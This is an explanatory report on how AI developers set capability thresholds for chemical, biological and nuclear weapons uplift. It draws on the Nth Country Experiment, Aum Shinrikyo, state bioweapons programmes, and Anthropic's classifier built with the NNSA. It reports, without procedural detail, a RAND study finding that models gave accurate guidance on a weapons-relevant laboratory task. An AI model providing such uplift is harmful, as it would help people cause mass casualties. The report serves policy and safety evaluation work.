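# Setting capability thresholds for AI help with weapons-relevant tasks by how hard the tasks are thought to be

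## What a capability threshold is and where difficulty comes in

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, stated in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or halt. AI companies have set such thresholds for several dangers, including cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons limit how much a model may help a person with a task before the developer must change its safeguards. Judging how much help matters requires some idea of how hard the task is for that person unaided. Estimates of that difficulty rest on a few historical cases, specialists' opinions, a small number of trials and evidence that governments keep partly secret.

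### The form of the commitment

According to Anthropic (2026), the company wrote the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such company policies as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

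Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of this conditional commitment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." In its main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. Y requires that even determined users reliably fail to get that advice out of the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer who cannot meet both requirements should neither deploy the model nor store it. Part of the rule's appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon can support the rule for bringing safeguards soon, and people who doubt the capability will ever arrive can expect the rule to require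 little beyond some testing.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be deployed if its safeguards are judged sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two decisions in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first decides whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and then whether the safeguards it has added make deployment or further training acceptable. Estimates of how hard a task is mainly affect the first decision.

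The form of capability thresholds is still changing. Anthropic found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" once models came near them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its policy as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

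### Four kinds of threshold

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from compute, risk and outcome thresholds.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This amount is easy to calculate, and a developer can forecast it early. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can give smaller models harmful abilities, and many large models have no such abilities.

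Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what people care about. Other industries have used them for decades. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Measuring different dangers in the same unit lets a company treat them consistently, and fixing the limit beforehand makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is tolerable. But aviation regulators have data on failures and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have almost no comparable record. A company that must stay under a risk limit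 also has a reason to produce low estimates.

A capability threshold is more closely tied to harm than a threshold based on computation and easier to test than one based on the probability of catastrophe, which is why the Frontier Model Forum finds it the most common kind. But it doesn't account for the conditions in which a model is used. The same model could be much more dangerous in one society than in another, depending on how many people want to misuse it and how well prepared the authorities are.

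Outcome thresholds, which Meta has adopted, start from a result that the developer regards as intolerable. The developer writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring about that result, then tests whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. This ties the test to real harm. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the difficulty is defining and evaluating scenarios that are both comprehensive and realistic.

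The four kinds of threshold can be used together. Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter and capability as the trigger for safeguards, with risk estimates helping to decide where to set the capability threshold. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk it accepts, then map the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit. Difficulty matters when mapping the pathways, because a pathway that almost nobody can complete carries little risk. They also warn that companies seem to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict.

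### Two jobs for an estimate of difficulty

The first step in setting a threshold is to choose which misuse routes to guard against. A misuse route is a general way an actor could cause mass harm, described by the actor, the kind of weapon and the stages of the work. Its bottleneck is the stage where the actor is most likely to fail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Difficulty matters for the "net new" criterion, which means that the actor could not already reach the outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021.

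The second job is to set the bar by deciding how much help would let an actor of a given skill overcome the difficulty. In most policies the actor is a novice, someone with a basic technical education but no specialist training in the field concerned. The help is called uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can achieve with a model than without it. Uplift is measured against a baseline, the tools and information that the actor is assumed to have anyway.

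An invented example shows how the two jobs differ. Suppose routes A, B and C would each do the same damage, and all pass any damage floor (the least harm that makes a route count). On each route, a novice has to clear two hurdles, know-how and materials. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances of clearing each. Suppose also that a capable model raises the chance of clearing the know-how hurdle to 0.95 on every route, but changes neither the materials hurdle nor the number of attempts.

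| Route | Know-how, no model | Materials | Successes per 1,000 attempts, no model | With model | Added by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (already easy) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 810 | 855 | 45 |
| B (short of knowledge) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 45 | 855 | 810 |
| C (short of materials) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| C after materials become easy to get | 0.05 | 0.90 | 45 | 855 | 810 |

Without AI, route A is by far the most dangerous of the three, but a threshold for AI advice would do little about it, because perfect safeguards on the model would prevent 45 successes and leave 810. Reducing the danger of A requires other measures, such as policing. On route C, a novice who gets good advice still lacks the materials. On B, the model supplies exactly what the novice lacks, and safeguards that withhold its advice prevent 810 successes in 1,000 attempts. So the developer aims the threshold at B. Sorting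 routes with a yes-or-no test such as "net new" has a drawback, since it discards A even though the model adds five times as many successes there as on C.

It also matters whether a threshold measures relative or absolute uplift. The model multiplies the chance of success by 19 on both B and C, so a threshold based on relative uplift would treat the two routes alike, even though the model adds 90 times as many successes on B as on C. Company policies use the terms "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, which don't specify either measure, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about what these terms mean.

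Once B is the target, the second job is to set how much the model can help before safeguards are due. Suppose the developer accepts at most 90 added successes per 1,000 attempts. If the chance of success at the materials stage is 0.90, the model may raise the chance at the know-how stage from 0.05 to 0.15. If the true chance for materials is 0.45, the same limit allows a rise to 0.25. The threshold for the model's advice on know-how therefore depends on how hard the materials stage is, even though the advice doesn't help with that stage.

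In the last row of the table, C's materials become easy to get, so C becomes like B. A model that gave no cause for concern on that route now needs safeguards, even though the model hasn't changed. If C's know-how had been easy all along, C would instead become like A, dangerous with or without AI, and safeguards on the model would again do little. To know which will happen, someone has to estimate how hard the know-how is to acquire while the shortage of materials still hides that difficulty.

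Some of this reasoning appears in real policies. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not get a non-expert past practical requirements such as laboratory access and materials, and concludes that crossing the usual biological threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. It also advises developers to test whether a model helps with acquiring materials and equipment, so they would need to check the assumption that advice leaves C's hurdle unchanged.

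### Tacit knowledge, the baseline and the ideal test

Some know-how is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher and can hardly pass on in writing. If most of B's know-how were tacit, written advice might raise the figure from 0.05 to only 0.20, and the model would add 135 successes instead of the 810 in the table. People have long disputed how much of the know-how in real weapons work is tacit. A lack of tacit knowledge also doesn't explain every failure. SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Homeland Security Newswire noted.

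Another difficulty is whether the baseline stays fixed or moves. OpenAI measures against the tools of 2021, while other companies compare a new model with whatever is available at the time, including other models. Suppose five models appear in succession, and each adds 20 successes per 1,000 attempts to what was possible with the one before. If the limit is 90 additional successes, the fifth model exceeds it when measured against a fixed baseline, with 100, but no model comes near it when the baseline moves. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". It also sees arguments against a fixed baseline, which ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI and puts a careful developer at a disadvantage when others release similar models with weaker safeguards. Companies still use different baselines, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the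 EU AI Act* lists this among the reasons regulators find biological evaluations hard to compare.

The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that would, in principle, measure uplift directly. Capable people without relevant expertise would get basic equipment, public sources and the model, try to produce a weapon, and be compared with a group that had everything except the model. Nobody could responsibly run this experiment. Developers can instead run uplift trials on harmless proxy tasks that seem about as hard as the dangerous ones, which is itself a judgement about difficulty. Far more often, they use question sets that are easier than the real work. (A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that could be run in practice, and it serves as the reference for less demanding tests.) A model that fails an easy test is probably well below the threshold, a finding known as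 a rule-out. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is above the threshold, because the real work is harder. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards due when tests place a model near the threshold and not only when it is clearly over.

### What companies promised at Seoul

A threshold rests on so many judgements that an outsider can assess it only if the company explains them. Sixteen companies promised to do so in voluntary commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to add "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and specific examples of intolerable situations. They can base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the context of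 deployment, provided that somebody can assess whether a model has breached them. The companies also undertook not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation would keep the risk below the threshold. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

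As an exception to the promise to explain, companies may withhold details whose publication would increase risk, but they should then share them with trusted actors such as their home governments. This exception covers a good deal for CBRN weapons, because a full account of why a company guards one route and not another would reveal which routes it believes are easy. Revealing this is an information hazard, a risk that arises from publishing true information.

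## Nuclear weapons: the Nth Country Experiment and estimates kept secret

Long before AI, governments had to estimate how hard it is to develop weapons and decide how much of the estimate to make public. After France tested its first bomb in 1960, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might come next, since nobody knew how many would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. That depended partly on how far a country could get without secret designs. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California (now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) investigated this by asking young physicists to design a bomb from public sources. The fullest public account of this Nth Country Experiment comes from the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents.

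### The experiment

The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified technology, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began work in May 1964. Robert Selden, who also had a new doctorate in physics, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were told to design an explosive with a "militarily significant" yield that would have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations, even if the nation built only a few.

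The physicists could read anything in the open literature and had unclassified computing and technical support. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that someone who knew the right answer might unintentionally give it away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

The laboratory had planned a one-year experiment. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", because there was no plan to build the device.

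The laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible, but the Department of Energy has withheld the report's conclusions about whether it was practicable. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told audiences that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. A State Department notice of the time called the design workable, and Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". These three accounts all trace back to the same laboratory, so they amount to a single judgement.

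The Department partly declassified the 1967 summary in 1995, after a freedom-of-information request. It removed even the list of public works the physicists had read, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). A second report, on the briefings Dobson and Selden gave to government agencies, became public more recently, with heavier cuts.

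### A test of design knowledge

The experiment tested whether a lack of secret design information would stop a small, able team, and it didn't stop this one. The physicists pointed out that they had advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, because they knew a bomb could be built and could draw on two decades of published research.

It is much less clear whether another team would have done as well. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, and he placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment also had only one team. Even a team with a 5 per cent chance of success would sometimes succeed at its first attempt, so a single success shows that the task was possible but is weak evidence of how often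 other teams would succeed.

This limits what the experiment can tell anyone who sets a threshold for AI. Most company thresholds concern novices, and a physicist with a doctorate and the support of a weapons laboratory is far from a novice. The result is more relevant to thresholds for skilled teams or states, where it suggests that the baseline was already high for design work in the 1960s. (A 2024 policy proposal also took the experiment as a model for testing AI systems.)

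Building a weapon also takes more than a design on paper. Frank recalled that after the Second World War many people believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder. The National Security Archive takes him to mean tacit knowledge. The experiment could not test for such knowledge, because its participants never had to build anything.

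They also did not have to obtain fissile material, whose nuclei split in the explosion, or to set up and run an organisation. They assumed that their imaginary country had factories and support laboratories. An appendix to the report, by C. R. Henry, estimated that plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build, in the prices of the day, and about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. Henry called producing the material the major expense of the whole weapon. The design, by comparison, had taken three person-years.

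The Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons development, thought in 2003 that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". The experiment had tested technical skill but not access to resources.

### What scarce materials do to a threshold

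When materials are hard to get, that limits how much harm good advice can add. On the hypothetical route C, the chance of getting the materials was 0.01, so even perfect know-how could produce no more than 10 successes per 1,000 attempts. The model's help added 9 successes per 1,000 attempts for a novice.

Now suppose a skilled team tries the same route, with a 0.60 chance of clearing the know-how hurdle. It succeeds 6 times in 1,000 without the model. The model's advice raises the know-how chance to 0.95, so the team, like the novice, succeeds 9.5 times, a gain of only 3.5. If the model instead didn't help with know-how but doubled the chance of getting the materials, from 0.01 to 0.02, the team would succeed 12 times, a gain of 6.

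When the main obstacle to building a weapon is getting the materials, a developer could allow a good deal of general advice and set a much stricter threshold for help in acquiring them. The threshold for advice has to be low when the main obstacle is knowledge.

A route limited by materials may still need a threshold for advice, for two reasons. First, each success on it may do more damage. If success on route C killed a hundred times as many people as success on another route, the 9 successes added on route C would do as much harm as 900 on the other. Second, governments keep the materials scarce, and an AI developer can't control whether they continue to do so. Scarcity is also less of an obstacle for a state than for a small group, because a state may be able to build the plants that Henry described.

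In biology the main worry is different. Steph Guerra, a biologist and policy researcher interviewed by RAND (2026), fears that AI will let more people reach the expertise that such work demands. That is closer to a route limited by knowledge, but not a pure case, because Guerra also lists help with getting around controls on materials among the three main dangers.

### Why Anthropic's thresholds stopped naming nuclear weapons

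Anthropic's policy used to have thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, the nearest modern equivalent of the imaginary country in Livermore's experiment. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, names only chemical and biological weapons.

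Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave no reason for dropping the other two. They guess that the company may now think radiological and nuclear risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. In its own history of the policy, the company describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't mention the removal.

Scarce materials would be a reasonable ground for the change for novices and small groups, but a weaker one for states. Anthropic may also have had a practical reason, since a private company can hardly assess its own models for nuclear risk. Without an explanation from Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether it revised its estimate of the danger, decided that the government was better placed to deal with it, or had some other motive. The reason matters because a revised estimate should be open to challenge if materials become easier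 to get, while leaving the matter to the government makes sense only as long as the government does the work.

The new version dropped the threshold but, according to Williams and Freund, lowered none of Anthropic's existing protections. The company had started using a filter for nuclear conversations in 2025.

### Grading a model without the answers

Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data". It is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. The Livermore physicists therefore needed security clearances even for work based entirely on public reading, and they could not have published what they wrote.

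To check whether a model gives correct answers about weapons design, an AI developer needs someone who knows the correct answers, but those people are not allowed to share them. Even marking the model's answers can reveal secrets, because the company learns which ones are right. Livermore's managers insisted on written communication for much the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

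Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal. The partnership started in April 2024, and its pilot phase was due to run through February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). For a year, NNSA staff probed its Claude models for dangerous knowledge in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than, say, energy or medicine, and wrote it at a classification level that allowed them to share it.

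Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The company could therefore act on the NNSA's judgement about which questions matter without seeing the secret evidence behind it. To test the classifier, Anthropic wrote artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. This method also protected the privacy of Claude's users, because the agency did not need to see their conversations.

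Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which would leave about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of 80. In real use, where harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, the classifier did raise false alarms on some discussions of news from the Middle East, which a later step in the company's review recognised as harmless.

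Anthropic's account describes the procedure and gives the accuracy figures, but it omits the list of signs and what the NNSA staff learned about Claude's abilities in their year of testing. An outsider can therefore judge roughly how well the filter works, but not how much nuclear uplift the model would provide without it, which is what someone would need to know to set a threshold.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier is useful. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The Nth Country Experiment weakens this argument, since its participants had no access to secrets either and still produced work that the government classified. But it doesn't show that a language model could do the same, and the NNSA's findings, which might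 settle the matter, are not public.

Such an arrangement also depends on good relations between a company and its government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military uses. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

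### What the government testers disclose

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for a wider range of national security risks. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also give it versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. The newer agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI has published the names of the companies and the number of evaluations, but only people with clearance can see the results of classified tests.

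Other parts of the American programme disclose less, keeping secret the rules of the tests and the list of participants as well as dangerous findings. In mid-2026 an executive order set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The White House completed the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The National Security Agency has a leading role, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Members of Congress have criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free,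 White House works with firms*, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute studies, among other things, how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons. It works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security agencies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. These partners have expertise that companies lack, but the Institute cannot publish in full any findings that rely on their secret evidence. It has been fairly open about which models it has tested. Its director told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that no organisation outside the United States had been given Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold further models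 from the Institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An allied government with its own cleared specialists is one of the few bodies that could check a secret American estimate, but it would need access to the model to do so.

The first tasks of the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, according to a government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will receive £100 million from the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing and access to models. Hindustan Times described a second aim, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's text does not state that aim. Testing models remains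 the work of the AI Security Institute, which was promised another £120 million in the same package, as Reid (2026) reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*.

The government has not said what the Lab will publish, and further details of its remit and operations had not emerged when Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* appeared. The Lab could still affect thresholds indirectly. If better detection and faster vaccines reduced the harm from an attack, a developer could accept somewhat more uplift for the same level of risk. But the developer would need to know how well those defences worked, which an attacker would also like to know.

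### Whether anyone can check a secret estimate

The objection to this secrecy is that an estimate nobody can examine may be wrong for years without anybody noticing. Safeguards come too late if officials overestimate how hard a task is, and models refuse to help students and researchers for no benefit if officials underestimate it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept what AI systems produce on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence.

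Officials make mistakes about what to keep secret. The National Security Archive thinks that the reviewers of the second Livermore report probably cut too much, because they seem to have removed information that the Department had already released in the first. The Archive has appealed. It could spot the apparent mistake only because the two reports overlapped, and no such comparison is possible with a single secret document.

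The argument against publishing a ranking of misuse routes by difficulty is that it would help attackers choose among them. Attackers have limited time and money, and an expert list of the most promising options would save them much of the work of deciding how to use it. Even the Archive, which exists to get documents released, finds it hard to fault the judgement that nuclear design information deserves special protection.

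Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different information. To check an estimate, an outsider needs to know who made it, what they had to work with, how they reached their judgement and how far they disagreed. An attacker wants the answer itself, such as a weapon design. The Department of Energy released the Nth Country Experiment's operating rules, the physicists' qualifications and the time they took. Readers can tell from these, without seeing the design, that the team was unusually able and that the test ignored materials. The criteria by which Livermore's experts judged the design credible remain secret, so readers have to trust that judgement.

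The same division could work for AI. Suppose five specialists each estimate the difficulty of twelve routes. They could publish their qualifications, the questions they answered and the spread of their estimates, with the routes identified only by number. If the highest and lowest estimates for a typical route differed by a factor of 50, a reader would know not to rely on a threshold that assumed the middle estimate was exact. The reader still couldn't tell whether the specialists had overlooked a route.

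Finding an omission of that kind requires a reviewer who can see everything. Livermore had such reviewers. Dobson and Selden spent more than a year presenting their work to cleared audiences, including the weapons designers at Los Alamos, who were well able to find fault with it. Anthropic's current policy requires a similar review when the company has heavily redacted a risk report on a "highly capable" model. An independent third party must then assess whether the redactions change the report's conclusions. Williams and Freund note that the bar for "highly capable" is very high, and that the company otherwise decides for itself what to redact. Since April 2026, the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic has also been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer.

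Reviewers with security clearances can catch errors, but they can't show the public their reasons. Their verdict is most useful when they are independent of the body they are reviewing. That is hard to arrange in the nuclear field because the government that holds the secrets also grants the clearances.

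## Past chemical and biological programmes and the dispute over hands-on skill

Nuclear weapons are hard to build in large part because the materials are scarce. Scarcity is less of a barrier for chemical and biological weapons, and much of the equipment also has civilian uses, so analysts have studied past programmes to find out what held them back. There were few such programmes, and most fell far short of their aims. Some researchers conclude that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, which written advice from an AI model could do little to supply. Others reply that people can put much of this knowledge into words, and that models already do.

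### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released a nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult also spent years working on biological weapons, but that work is not known to have harmed anyone.

The most detailed study of both efforts is *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) with the help of former cult leaders, some of them on death row. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member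 was a medical doctor.

Sources disagree about whether that amounts to real expertise. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, says the cult had a team of specialists that included microbiologists, while Bleek notes that the head of the programme was not a microbiologist. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said in a podcast interview (Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that nobody involved had relevant expertise. If Olvera is right, the cult's failure suggests that such work is hard even for specialists, but if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, it shows only that the work is hard for people without relevant expertise.

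The cult faced several kinds of barrier at once. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the CNAS study, stressed that the cult lacked a "hands-on feel" for the laboratory work. He also described leaders who exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. The police were remarkably lax, but their occasional actions frightened the cult into shelving its programmes several times. In 1990, for example, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities.

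Bleek concludes that the failure had as much to do with bungling as with the task's inherent difficulty, and that a later group might be less inept. He also calls the failure overdetermined, since a cult that had got past one obstacle would probably have failed at the next. It is therefore hard to judge from Aum's case how much any single kind of help would have changed the outcome. Good advice might have removed some obstacles, but it would not have made the leaders honest with Asahara or eased their fear of the police.

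### State programmes

States had far more money and far better scientists, but they also struggled. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how it organises and manages the work. Her 2014 book of the same title compared the biological programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum.

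The American programme lasted almost three decades and built up everything needed for research, production and testing. It never produced a weapon that suited the military's needs, according to a review of the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. The book attributes this to poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. The Soviet programme had greater resources and produced hundreds of tons of one agent, but it still disappointed its leaders. Rigid planning and secrecy led its staff to follow "correct" procedures and even to fake results.

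Even excellent scientists took years to learn weapons work. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a Soviet facility, founded in the 1970s, whose staff were already leading experts in their civilian field. They needed about five years to acquire weapons-specific expertise, even with teachers from an older weapons institute. American veterans told her that they had started from nothing and needed about two decades.

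Iraq and South Africa had smaller programmes and had to hide them. Secrecy makes it harder to learn, because people who don't know what their colleagues are doing can't ask them for help. Secrecy also leads managers to choose staff for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with party loyalists, and in South Africa a dentist trusted by the head of the programme ran one facility for a time.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admires the book, points out in Eden and colleagues that it never defines success. South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure, provided the assassination weapons that were its main task. The Soviet Union was still struggling to perfect a battlefield weapon years after an accidental release from one of its facilities in 1979. By Hymans's account, that accident might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the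 town. A programme can therefore fail by its generals' standards and still be capable of more damage than any minimum an AI developer would choose for a threshold, so estimates of difficulty based on counting failures need to specify what the programmes failed to do.

The causes are also hard to separate, because the book lists eight kinds of influence on a programme, from management style to foreign help, but covers only five programmes. Hymans asks how the Soviet Union achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book claims. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation, which the book counts as barriers, may have protected its scientists from political interference.

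### The case that written advice changes little

If skill is the main barrier, a capability threshold should depend on whether a model can pass that skill on. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks models mostly can't. Her best evidence, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a transfer inside the Soviet programme. A Russian institute had designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a production facility in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Starting production took five years, partly because the staff needed three years to adapt the process to their site after the visitors had filled the gaps in their knowledge.

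These were professionals with state support, and their instructions came from the people who had done the work. A novice with a chatbot would have less training, less support and less expert guidance. But the comparison is inexact because a model, unlike a document, can answer questions when something goes wrong.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a user needs some expertise to judge whether a model's response is correct. Models make serious errors in laboratory instructions, as they did in the 2025 trial with novices, and a non-expert can't spot them. Even when the instructions are correct, the user has to adapt them at the bench to the local equipment and conditions.

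She also thinks that people who expect AI to supply tacit knowledge define it too narrowly, as a set of tips someone could write down. Some personal skill is unconscious, so its owner can't describe it. Some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in an organisation's habits. On this view, a lone actor lacks more than skill, because no individual can hold all the knowledge a programme needs.

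She illustrated the issue to Hear This Idea with an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western colleagues suspected them of making the results up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory that the trick was to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists then needed about a year of practice to match his results.

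The trick fits in one sentence, and a model that had read that sentence could repeat it, but the year of practice is harder to replace. Seeing the method work also made it easier to persist for a year, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards the confidence this gave as part of what a teacher passes on.

### The reply from RAND

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, reject the premise that the need for tacit knowledge is a reliable safeguard. They think safety assessments have underestimated the danger by relying on that premise and on inadequate tests.

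The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) sets out an argument that starts from the definition of tacit knowledge, which stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. The test is whether a model could put into words the guidance for each of the separate capabilities that make up this knowledge. If a model could do so for all of them, no barrier of tacit knowledge would remain.

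Brent and McKelvey cite the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training, using what he found online. His notes describe choices between alternatives and repeated problems that no instructions had covered, which he worked through without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey conclude that persistence and accessible information can replace an apprenticeship. They also cite a series of conversations with three models from 2024, all since superseded. They judged the models' guidance on a weapons-relevant laboratory task to be accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

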